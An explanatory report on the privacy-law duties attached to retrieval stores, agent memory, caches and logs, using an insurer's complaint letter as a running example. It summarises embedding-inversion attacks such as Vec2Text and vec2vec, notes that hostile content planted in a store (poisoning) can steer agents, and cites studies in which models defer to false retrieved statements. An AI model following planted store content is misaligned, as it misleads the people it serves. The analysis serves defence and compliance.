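# Obligations that attach to retrieval stores and memory in deployed AI systems

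## What a deployed AI system stores outside its weights

An AI assistant consists of a language model and the data stored around it. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed after deployment, but the surrounding data changes all the time. It includes document collections with their search indexes, notes about users from earlier sessions, stored answers, logs and backups. The assistant draws on much of this data when it composes an answer, so anyone who can change the data can change what the assistant says without changing the model. Much of the data also concerns particular people, who have legal rights over it. Whoever runs such a store therefore has to know what is in it, who put it there, who can read it and how to remove something from it.

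For example, an insurer might run an assistant that answers questions from customers and its own claims staff. A customer writes to complain that the insurer refused her claim for water damage, and the insurer loads her letter into the retrieval store, the searchable collection from which the assistant fetches passages. The store holds the letter as six chunks (short stretches of text) and six embeddings (lists of numbers that represent those chunks). The assistant's memory holds a one-line summary, two stored answers repeat parts of the letter, and log lines record the searches that fetched it. The insurer also makes a full backup every night and keeps the last 30, so after a month the backups alone contain 180 chunk copies, six in each backup.

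### From document to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, brings the letter into an answer. The system searches a document store for passages related to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a language model joined to an index of Wikipedia. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, describes the version now common in organisations.

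The operator first splits each document into chunks, the units that the system will store and fetch. Lewis and colleagues cut every article into separate 100-word pieces, producing 21 million chunks. Cutting at a fixed length takes little effort but is crude, and the Datenschutzkonferenz points out that it can destroy connections in the text. In the complaint letter, a fixed cut might leave "I reported this on 3 March" in one chunk and what she reported in another. Some operators instead have a language model divide documents by meaning.

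An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, built so that texts with similar content get lists of numbers that lie close together. A vector database stores these lists along with the chunks, or with links to them. (An embedding looks like noise to a human reader, though embedding inversion can reconstruct text from it.)

When a claims handler asks "Why does this customer think the refusal was wrong?", the same embedding model converts the question into an embedding. A search component, the retriever, finds the chunks whose embeddings are nearest to the question's. The system adds those chunks to the question, and the language model answers from the combined prompt. The system repeats these steps for every question. An operator who changes the embedding model generally has to embed the whole store again, because the old and new embeddings are not comparable.

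The search finds passages that resemble the question, which may not include everything relevant to it. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that the search may miss if-then reasoning spread over a long text, because the parts are logically connected but not similar. Insurance policies are especially prone to this problem. If clause 4 excludes water damage and clause 19 makes an exception for burst pipes, a question that resembles clause 4 may retrieve only the exclusion.

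### Measuring closeness

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

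This example uses embeddings with three entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. If the handler's question becomes (1, 2, 2), its length is 3. The chunk in which the customer disputes the refusal is (2, 3, 6), and the chunk with her address and policy number is (6, 2, −3). Both have length 7, so each similarity is the dot product divided by 3 × 7 = 21. For the dispute chunk, the dot product is 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 and the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. For the address chunk, the dot product is 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 and the similarity is 4/21, or about 0.19. The retriever fetches the dispute chunk because its similarity is higher.

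Lewis and colleagues ranked chunks by dot product alone. This gives the same order as cosine similarity whenever all the stored embeddings have the same length, as they do here.

### How an HNSW index finds neighbours

Comparing a question with 21 million embeddings one at a time is slow, and the work grows in proportion to the store's size. Many systems instead use an HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World) index, a layered graph that links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. Malkov and Yashunin introduced it in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016). The top layer has a few embeddings joined by long links, like motorways in a road network. Each layer below adds more embeddings and shorter links, and the bottom layer contains every embedding.

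The program adds embeddings to the index one at a time and assigns each a random top layer, with higher layers being much less likely. With the inventors' recommended setting and 16 links per element, about one embedding in 16 appears above the bottom layer and one in 256 appears two layers up. The program then searches from the top layer down, moving at each step to the neighbour closest to the new embedding. In each of the new embedding's layers, it collects candidate neighbours and links to a selection of them. It skips a candidate that is closer to an already chosen neighbour than to the new embedding, so that the links do not all point into one tight cluster. If a neighbour now has too many links, the program prunes them. Adding a single chunk of the complaint letter can therefore alter the link lists of chunks from other people's letters.

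A search likewise starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer. It keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the question until no neighbour is closer than the current point, then drops down a layer and repeats. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and stops once the nearest unexplored candidate is farther from the question than the worst one on the list. A longer list makes the search slower but more accurate.

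HNSW search is approximate. A greedy search is guaranteed to reach the true nearest neighbour only in a graph that nobody can build efficiently for general data, and HNSW approximates that graph with a limited number of links. The usual measure of quality is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. Finding nine of the true ten gives a recall of 0.9. Approximate results are good enough for most purposes, but an empty search result does not prove that a store contains nothing about a given customer.

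The 2016 paper gives procedures for inserting elements, choosing neighbours and searching, but none for deleting elements. Databases often use soft deletion instead, which marks a record so that queries skip it.

### What an agent keeps between sessions

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers add memory as a separate component, especially for agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, sorts this memory into kinds in its February 2026 guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. The right-hand column applies that scheme to the insurer.

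| Kind of memory | What it holds | In the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Earlier exchanges within the current run | What the customer has typed so far in this chat |
| Long-term, semantic | Facts and concepts, often as a running profile of the user | "Disputes refusal of water-damage claim" |
| Long-term, episodic | Past events and actions, reusable as worked examples | The steps taken in an earlier complaint |
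| Long-term, procedural | Rules for doing tasks, which the agent may refine itself | "Ask for the claim number before searching" |
| Operating logs | Records of what each component did | The line showing that a search fetched chunk 4 |

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces these labels to the psychologist Endel Tulving's work on human memory, which the CoALA framework applied to language-model agents. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) counts any record of a concrete experience as episodic, including single tool calls and conversation turns, while the AEPD emphasizes past sequences that teach the agent how to do a task. Because usage varies somewhat, it is safer to ask a vendor what a memory feature stores than to rely on the vendor's label for it.

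Entries also change from one kind to another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that handles returns for a shop. The agent stores an episodic record of each request, and after hundreds of them it may condense the pattern into a general rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. That rule is a derived memory, meaning that the system wrote it from earlier material. The insurer's one-line summary of the complaint is also a derived memory. A derived memory may contain none of the original's wording, so it is hard to find by searching for the text of the letter.

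Logs are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as part of the assistant's knowledge. The AEPD groups them with what it calls "shadow memory". When several business processes share a model, its logs collect the prompts from all of them, including any retrieved chunks added to those prompts. The handler's question about the water-damage claim may therefore leave another copy of part of the letter in a log, possibly at an outside supplier.

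Long-term memory can be stored in plain files, ordinary database tables or a vector database, which the agent searches for its notes in much the same way as it searches for documents. A very long prompt is no substitute. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a larger prompt improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next one on their own. The survey raises the concern that a stored entry can come back in any number of later sessions, long after the conversation that produced it.

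### Caches

A cache stores a result so that the system does not have to compute it again. The three kinds relevant here behave differently when the underlying documents change.

An embedding cache stores the numbers computed for a piece of text, and the system looks them up if the same text appears again.

An answer cache stores whole answers for reuse. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) describes the usual design. The system embeds each incoming question and compares it with earlier ones. If the cosine similarity reaches a set threshold, the system returns the old answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the model and stores the new answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a question that scores 0.95 against one from last week gets last week's answer. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) identifies the weak point as the need to decide whether an answer generated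 for one request is still valid for another.

The last kind keeps intermediate model state. A model reading a prompt computes arrays of numbers, called key-value (KV) states, that let it refer back to earlier words. Suppliers save these states for the opening of a prompt so that a later request with the same opening can skip computing them. The cache holds the arrays but not the text, according to OpenAI, and a request can reuse them only if the whole opening matches.

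The saved model state and the cached answers behave differently when the insurer corrects an error in chunk 4. The next prompt that includes chunk 4 no longer matches the saved state from the correction onward, so the model reads the corrected text. The two cached answers are matched on the question, which has not changed, so the system keeps returning the error until somebody clears them or they expire.

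Model state is also short-lived, at least with the large suppliers. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, and entries are deleted promptly afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching* page, the ordinary cache is cleared within an hour of its last use, and an extended version lasts up to 24 hours. OpenAI lets customers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours and may keep entries longer. The operator of an answer cache sets its lifetime, which could be unlimited.

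Even when the text matches exactly, reusing saved state can give different results from reading the text afresh. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment on a cache for a model's reasoning in which reused state led to different decisions than state recomputed from the same visible text, because the reused state carried traces of the context in which the system first built it.

### One entry, a different answer

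Stored data can change a system's answers even when its weights stay the same. In an early test, Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between those dates, then put the same questions to the same model with each index, leaving its weights unchanged. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% in one pairing and 4% in the other.

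That test replaced an entire index, but a single false sentence can be enough to change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a flat statement of a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with the false statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate dropped to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Telling a model to use its own knowledge cut the rate much further, to between 6% and 71% across five models. The wording around a retrieved passage therefore also affects the answer, but a typical RAG prompt tells the model to rely on the documents, and models defer most under that instruction.

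Other results look less extreme. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) altered the retrieved text for 2,250 questions by swapping names, shifting dates, inserting contradictions or adding distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models between 76% and 79%. These scores may overstate the models' resistance to bad documents. Gemini scored only 44.7% with no documents, so the altered passages must still have contained a lot of useful material. Gemini also wrote the alterations, which may have made them less effective against Claude. In a harsher test, where the retrieved text asserted a popular misconception, accuracy with ordinary RAG was 15.0%. Models can therefore answer many questions correctly from partly wrong text, but they usually answer incorrectly when a passage plainly states a falsehood.

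A memory entry can change an answer without stating any fact. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety, each with a few points that the user needs to hear. The only change was one added line of memory, "Prefers short, simple answers". The share of answers that left out at least one critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Shortness alone does not explain the omissions, since one 23-word answer from Gemini about where to run a generator kept the vital warning. If the insurer's summary of the complaint ended with "prefers brief replies", the customer might never hear about the appeal deadline.

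Such an effect could come from the conversation rather than the saved note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) separates the two with a benchmark in which a user makes a claim in one chat and the agent is asked related questions in a later one. The benchmark then subtracts the failures that occur when the claim stayed in the first chat. Lin and colleagues report that the saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and that editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. An attacker can also influence agents through their notes, and placing false or hostile content in a store for this purpose is known as poisoning.

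### Editing a store and changing weights

An operator can open a chunk, read it, correct it and see the result in the next answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this among the main attractions of their design, in which the memory is plain text that people can read and write. By contrast, no particular weight in a model corresponds to the complaint letter, and changing what the model has learned takes further training.

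According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, adding retrieved text to a prompt can strongly influence the output but does not change the model, and operators can easily update, delete and disclose the contents of the vector database. The AEPD says that an agent that "learns" by adapting to a user generally does so by writing to memory, without retraining its model, although a supplier may separately use the same data to improve a model.

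The vector database is easy to correct on its own, but correcting chunk 4 there doesn't change the backups or the memory summary that the system wrote from the old text. Correcting the database also doesn't fix problems in the model. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, an unlawfully trained model remains unlawfully trained when used in a RAG system, and its learned knowledge can affect answers that should rest only on the documents. Some designs fall between a readable store and model weights. Lin and colleagues describe a memory held in a matrix of numbers, which each new experience updates while the model's weights stay fixed. Nobody can read individual facts from the matrix, so correcting one requires first working out which updates produced it.

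### Legal roles and sources of duty

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. The controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. The processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The data subject is the person the data are about. In the example, the insurer is the controller, and a hosting company that runs the vector database for it is a processor. The customer is a data subject, as is anyone else she identifies in the letter, such as a plumber or a neighbour. The AEPD suggests determining an outside service's role by asking what it would be if people did the work without an agent. A travel agency that books trips for a firm's employees is a processor, and it remains one if an agent places the bookings.

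Most of the duties discussed here come from the GDPR, including those on the rights of data subjects, the terms that a controller must agree with a processor (Article 28) and the security of processing (Article 32). The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, can add others. The AEPD mentions it and the Data Act as possible sources of obligations for agents. Security rules from general cybersecurity law, sector regulators or contracts govern access, logging and recovery. Court orders can conflict with these duties, because a company in litigation may have to preserve records that a customer has asked it to erase.

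## Deciding whether embeddings and memories are personal data, and who answers for them

The GDPR's duties apply to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The customer's letter is clearly personal data, since it contains her name and policy number. Its embeddings are harder to classify because they are lists of numbers with no name in them. Some organisations keep embeddings instead of text because they believe nobody can turn the numbers back into words. If that were true, the insurer might be able to keep the six embeddings indefinitely, whatever the customer asked.

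### The legal test

Information is personal data only if it relates to a person and somebody can identify that person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains both requirements in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July. Information can relate to people because it describes them, because someone uses it to evaluate or influence them, or because using it affects their rights and interests. Identifying people means telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. For example, "the plumber who came on 3 March" identifies a particular man to anyone who can find out who came.

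Recital 26 of the GDPR counts only means of identification that are "reasonably likely to be used". It leaves open whose means count, which was the issue in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB argued that Deloitte had received no personal data because it could not identify anyone.

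The Court ruled on 4 September 2025 that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, and that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot undo the coding (Jones Day, *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*, 2025). The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written each one. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same words (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

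The same list of numbers can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. Data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. Under the case law, a holder can disregard a method of identification that is impossible, that takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or that the law prohibits.

### Isolation, linkage and inference

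The draft guidelines turn this into three criteria. Neither their legal analysis nor their glossary mentions embeddings, so an operator has to apply the general rules. The closest passage is about AI models and synthetic data, which represent correlations in the original data and which someone can query to infer new facts about a person. A text embedding is more like an ordinary record, because it comes from a single piece of text.

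"No Record Isolation" concerns whether the data contains a unique combination of values relating to one individual. An embedding with 1,536 entries almost certainly does, because two different letters will almost never produce the same values.

"No Linkage" concerns matching the data with information about the same person held elsewhere. Embeddings are weak here because someone can match them without inverting them. Anyone who has a copy of the letter, split in the same way, can run it through the same embedding model and look for a matching embedding in the store. A match shows that the store contains this customer's complaint.

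"No Inference" concerns whether someone could draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. Suppose an attacker decodes an embedding from the insurer's complaints folder as "a customer is unhappy about a refused claim". Most letters in the folder would fit that description. The EDPB suggests repeating the inference on a version of the data made without the person's record. If the conclusion stays the same, it didn't come from that person's data.

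Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the holder has to check whether the failure would let anyone with access single out a person. Holders can simplify the assessment by ignoring differences between the parties who might try to identify someone, but they may then treat some anonymous data as personal.

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final wording may differ. The GDPR's definition of personal data could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have provided that data is not necessarily personal just because it could be used to identify someone. In February, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject it, arguing that it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly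 narrow the concept of personal data.

Member state governments took the same view. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or similar). The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists its industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible for the file. When White wrote on 22 October, Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, which it must do before final negotiations can start. Because governments and regulators both oppose the narrower definition, an operator would be unwise to rely on its being adopted.

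### Turning an embedding back into text

Whether an embedding is legally personal data depends heavily on what its holder can recover from it. According to *ALGEN* (2025), researchers could by 2020 recover over half the words of a text from its embedding, though not their order. Morris and colleagues changed opinion in 2023 with Vec2Text.

Vec2Text works by guessing a text from its embedding and then correcting the guess. The attacker needs the stolen embedding and the ability to run the same embedding model on texts of their choice, which anyone can do with a commercial model by paying for access. Beforehand, the attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains two language models on the results: an inverter, which learns to write a text from an embedding, and a corrector, which learns to improve a guess.

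In the earlier example, the chunk in which the customer disputes the refusal had the embedding (2, 3, 6). The inverter's first guess might be "A customer asks about her policy". The attacker embeds this guess and gets, say, (6, 2, 3), whose cosine similarity to the chunk's embedding is 36/49, or about 0.73. The corrector takes in the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, then writes a new guess, such as "A customer disputes a refusal". If the new guess has the embedding (3, 2, 6), the similarity rises to 48/49, or about 0.98. The attacker repeats the correction until the similarity stops rising.

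At its best, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). This still widely known figure is not a good guide to the commercial models operators now use. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained the same attack for three embedding models and tried it on 800 short texts in each of five categories, with at most five corrections per text. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitals, in two of the categories.

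| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Reconstructions that narrowly missed the exact text were also close to it in meaning. Reconstructions of ordinary prose averaged above 87 out of 100 for similarity across every model and category. Computer code was much harder to recover.

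These rates don't carry over directly to the insurer's store. Every test text was 60 to 80 characters long, while a 100-word chunk is several times longer. The health texts were requests to a chatbot, and stock openings like "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess than a patient's notes or a complaint. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often names and numbers came through correctly, which would matter most to a privacy officer. An attacker who recovers "refused water-damage claim" but gets the policy number wrong learns that a customer's claim was refused, but may not be able to identify the customer.

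It is more worrying how little effort the attack takes, because the law would disregard a method that took disproportionate effort. Training both models against OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards, and decoding a text afterwards takes only a few steps. A small company or a moderately determined criminal could do that. The EDPB says that most documented re-identification techniques need limited resources and run on ordinary hardware, and that AI agents will probably cut the time and cost further.

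### Inversion without the original model

Work since 2025 has weakened the protection an operator gets from keeping its embedding model secret or closed to outside queries. *ALGEN* needs only a small number of leaked samples, whereas earlier attacks needed far more, 100,000 in one case. The correction model in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) works on embedding models that did not exist when it was trained. Zero2Text, a 2026 attack described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no leaked samples and no training, but the attacker must be able to query the victim's model.

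*Embedding Inference Attack* concludes that all the reconstruction attacks it compares require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The vec2vec method, described in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), requires neither. The attacker starts with embeddings from an unknown model, plus a different model that they can run freely. The method relies on embedding models arranging texts in similar patterns relative to one another, even though the numbers themselves look unrelated.

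Jha and colleagues train a translator to move embeddings from the unknown model's space into the known one. They reward it for producing embeddings indistinguishable from the known model's own, for returning each embedding to its starting point after a round trip, and for preserving the distances between embeddings. The attacker can then use inversion tools built for known models.

For some pairs of models, this extracted information about as many as 80% of emails and 67% of tweets. The email figure comes from only 50 emails, and the standard of success was low, since an output counted if another AI model, GPT-4o, judged that it revealed anything about the original. One email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came out as "The upcoming expense statement", followed by a garbled date. Other outputs included names of people and companies, so information does leak,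 but the outputs are far from word-for-word copies.

In another test, Jha and colleagues tried to identify conditions in patient records from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one of the ten best guesses was correct for 9% to 90% of records, depending on the pair of models. The best scores came from pairs built on the same base. In the best case, the attacker would have done even better without the translation, because the two models' embeddings were already compatible.

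The translator also works better when the stolen collection is larger. With 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model, it matched 1% of test texts to their correct counterparts among 8,192 candidates. With 50,000 it matched 81%, and with a million, 92%. At six chunks a letter, 50,000 embeddings is about 8,300 letters, which a large insurer could easily hold. The method would fail for someone who stole only this customer's six embeddings. However, the training and test texts in that experiment came from the same collection. On medical records, the match rate varied from 1% to 100% between pairs of models. The training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has since proposed a simpler version that uses linear transformations.

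Some operators add random noise to embeddings before storing them. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove this noise before reconstructing the text. The EDPB is also wary of noise because noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways. An operator who relies on noise should test the protected embeddings against an attacker who knows it is there.

### The same embedding in three hands

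For the insurer, an embedding of the customer's letter is personal data because the vector database links it to a chunk or a customer file, and the insurer knows whose file it is. If the insurer deleted the chunk's text but kept the embedding, the embedding would still be personal data as long as an identifier, a backup or the claims file linked it to the customer. The insurer can also make that link by embedding her letter again and finding the match.

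If the cloud host is a processor, data that is personal for the insurer is also personal for the host, even if the host sees only numbers. According to the EDPB, when an organisation handles data on someone else's behalf, whether the data is personal depends on that party's perspective. Otherwise controllers could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. EDPS v SRB might suggest that the host holds anonymous data, but the host's own ability to identify people matters only when it acts independently, for example by using customers' embeddings to develop its own product.

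Before any theft, the insurer might ask whether a potential thief counts as someone who could identify the customer. The EDPB lists cybercriminals among the parties that may be relevant and accepts that a legal prohibition won't stop all of them. It also says that where data has appropriate security controls, access counts as a reasonably likely means only for authorised users. For a well-protected store, the possibility of theft alone does not settle whether the data is personal.

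The theft of the insurer's embeddings is a personal data breach even if the thief can't invert them, because they were already personal data in the insurer's hands. Whether the thief can invert them affects the risk to people, which determines whom the insurer must notify. Under Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR, it must notify the authority unless a risk to people is unlikely, and must tell the people affected if the risk is high. Many vector databases store the text next to the embedding, in which case the thief can read it without inverting anything.

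It is disputed whether embeddings are personal data when an independent recipient holds nothing else. Suppose the insurer gives a university a file of embeddings for research on search methods, without names, text or customer numbers, and lets the university decide how to use them. The EDPB would assess the file from the university's perspective, as it does in an example about a hospital and a research institute.

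One can reasonably argue that the file is anonymous for the university, because nobody there has the letters or the customer list. Published attacks have not been shown to recover names reliably from 100-word chunks, and vec2vec doesn't work if the file is small and the model unknown. Even a perfect reconstruction may identify no one, since a sentence like "I reported this on 3 March" could have come from thousands of people.

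For most real files, the argument against anonymity is stronger. A dataset is anonymous only if every person in it is protected, so a technique counts as successful even if it identifies just one. One chunk with a name, an unusual job and an address could be enough. Someone may also be able to work out which model produced the embeddings. The number of entries in each embedding narrows the possibilities (OpenAI's smaller model produced 1,536 in the tests above and Mistral's 1,024), and a researcher could try several popular models. The holder also has to consider foreseeable improvements in technology and anyone it is reasonably likely to pass the file to. A promise not to attempt inversion is of limited help, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law.

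The sensible default is to treat text embeddings as personal data if the source text was. A holder who claims otherwise should test its own stored embeddings against current attacks and keep the results, because the EDPB expects documentation and recommends periodic reassessment.

### Memories and mixed stores

Memory entries are usually easier to classify than embeddings, because people can read them. The entry "Disputes refusal of water-damage claim" describes the customer. "Prefers brief replies" also relates to her, because the assistant uses it to decide how to treat her, even if it is wrong. Her opinion of the refusal is personal data under EDPS v SRB, and there seems to be no reason to treat a summary of it in her profile differently.

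It is less clear whether general rules that an agent derives from the cases it handles are personal data. In the EDPB's example, someone could infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man named Connor likes green, but the statement remains anonymous because the inference relies on knowledge of the population at large. A rule that complaints about burst pipes need a plumber's report is similar if the agent derived it from hundreds of claims. But if the agent wrote "be careful with claims from the old mill house" after reading one letter, the rule may identify the woman who lives there. The EDPB's with-and-without comparison suggests checking whether the agent would have written the rule without her letter.

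Most retrieval stores mix personal data with policy wordings and product brochures, which are not about any individual. The EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless the operator handles the parts separately. The insurer therefore has good reason to keep policy clauses and customer letters in different indexes. Otherwise its deletion, access and security procedures must also cover the brochures.

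### Why an index has duties of its own

The insurer may have an excellent reason to keep the letter in its claims file, but that does not automatically justify making it searchable through an assistant. The best-known authority for treating storage and search separately is the Court of Justice's 2014 decision in Google Spain (C-131/12). A Spanish man had complained that searches for his name led to 1998 newspaper notices about an auction connected with his social security debts. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, took no action against the newspaper because it had published the notices lawfully, but ordered Google to act.

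The Court held that Google was a controller for its own indexing, while the newspaper remained responsible for the page. Google could be required to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page stayed online lawfully. The Court's main reason was that a search by name gives any internet user a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble.

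Part of this reasoning applies well to a private RAG index. Indexing and retrieving personal data are themselves processing, so the insurer needs a purpose and a legal basis for both. An assistant also does more than return a list of links, because it can write the overview of the person. A handler who types the customer's name might get a paragraph that combines her complaint, her payment history and a remark from an old phone call.

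Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Google and the newspaper were separate organisations, while the insurer is responsible for both the file and the index, so the case does not add a second controller. The Court was also concerned with publication to the whole internet, and a claims assistant may serve a few hundred employees. The Court's remedy would also be less effective here, because hiding the letter from searches for the customer's name would still leave it available to anyone who asked about refused claims for burst pipes. The analogy is closest when an operator indexes outside material, such as news articles or online reviews of tradespeople, and so makes scattered information about a person easy to find.

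A 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever, explicitly covered embeddings. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The final order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from those accounts. It also required the company to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them, and to delete models and algorithms developed with users' biometric information. The order defined a face embedding as data, such as a numeric vector, derived from an image of a person's face.

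The Everalbum order is a settlement under US consumer protection law, so it does not bind other companies and is not a ruling on the GDPR. Face embeddings are also easier to classify as personal data than text embeddings, because companies create them to tell people apart. Still, the FTC listed each kind of data that Everalbum had to destroy, rather than assuming that deleting the photos would also remove the embeddings.

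### Dividing responsibility between deployer, host and supplier

The insurer usually relies on several companies to run the assistant, and each sees different data. The table shows how responsibility is usually divided among them under the GDPR.

| Party | What it receives | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, which deploys the assistant | Letters, memories and answers | Controller |
| Host of the vector database | Embeddings, often with the chunks | Processor |
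| Supplier of the embedding model | The text of every chunk and question | Processor |
| Supplier of the language model | Prompts, including retrieved chunks and memories | Processor |

The embedding supplier may store nothing in the vector database, but it receives the whole letter in plain text when the insurer builds the index. If the insurer later re-embeds the collection, the supplier receives all of it again. If the insurer runs an open model on its own computers, the model's developer receives none of this text and has no role in the store.

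As a processor, the host is directly obliged to secure the data, keep records of its processing and tell the insurer about breaches. But the insurer must answer the customer and show that the whole arrangement is lawful. It cannot avoid this by buying a managed memory service whose contents it never sees. As the EDPB notes, the Court of Justice has held that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data if it helps decide why and how the processing happens.

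EDPS v SRB also prevents the insurer from leaving its suppliers out of the privacy notice on the ground that they receive only meaningless numbers. The SRB made a similar argument about Deloitte and lost, because the test was what the SRB itself knew when it collected the comments. The customer's data was personal for the insurer when she sent the letter, so the insurer has to disclose the suppliers, or at least the categories of supplier, that will receive it.

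A supplier's role can change when it uses the data for its own purposes. If the language-model company keeps the handler's prompts to train its next model, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes it a controller rather than a processor for that use, because it has decided the purpose itself. The insurer then needs a legal basis for handing over the data, and the company needs one for the training. Whether the company trains on prompts can depend on a single account setting or a clause in the terms of service, so the person responsible for the store should check both before loading any letters.

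## Telling a person what is stored about them and how it was used

The customer may ask the insurer what its assistant has stored about her. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her the right to access her personal data, and Article 16 gives her the right to have errors corrected. The insurer normally has one month to respond.

According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, these rights apply to prompts, outputs, reference documents and the vector database wherever they contain personal data, and an operator can generally honour the rights there. It considers how to honour them in the language model itself a largely unsolved problem. In the store, it is hard to find everything that concerns the person.

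### What the reply has to contain

The customer is entitled to know whether the insurer processes her data and to receive a copy. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) lists other information she can ask for, including the purposes, the categories of data, the recipients and the planned retention period. The recipients include the companies that supply the embedding model and the language model. Article 12(5) lets the insurer charge a fee or refuse if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for example because she keeps repeating it. A request isn't excessive just because the store is hard to search.

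The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), which advises EU institutions on rules that closely match the GDPR, recommends working out whether a request concerns training data, prompts or outputs. An operator with a retrieval store should add documents, memories, caches and logs to that list. In one example from the guidance, an institution tells someone that it keeps no chatbot conversations after 30 days. The insurer could give that answer only after checking that no memory entry or cached answer remained after the chat was deleted.

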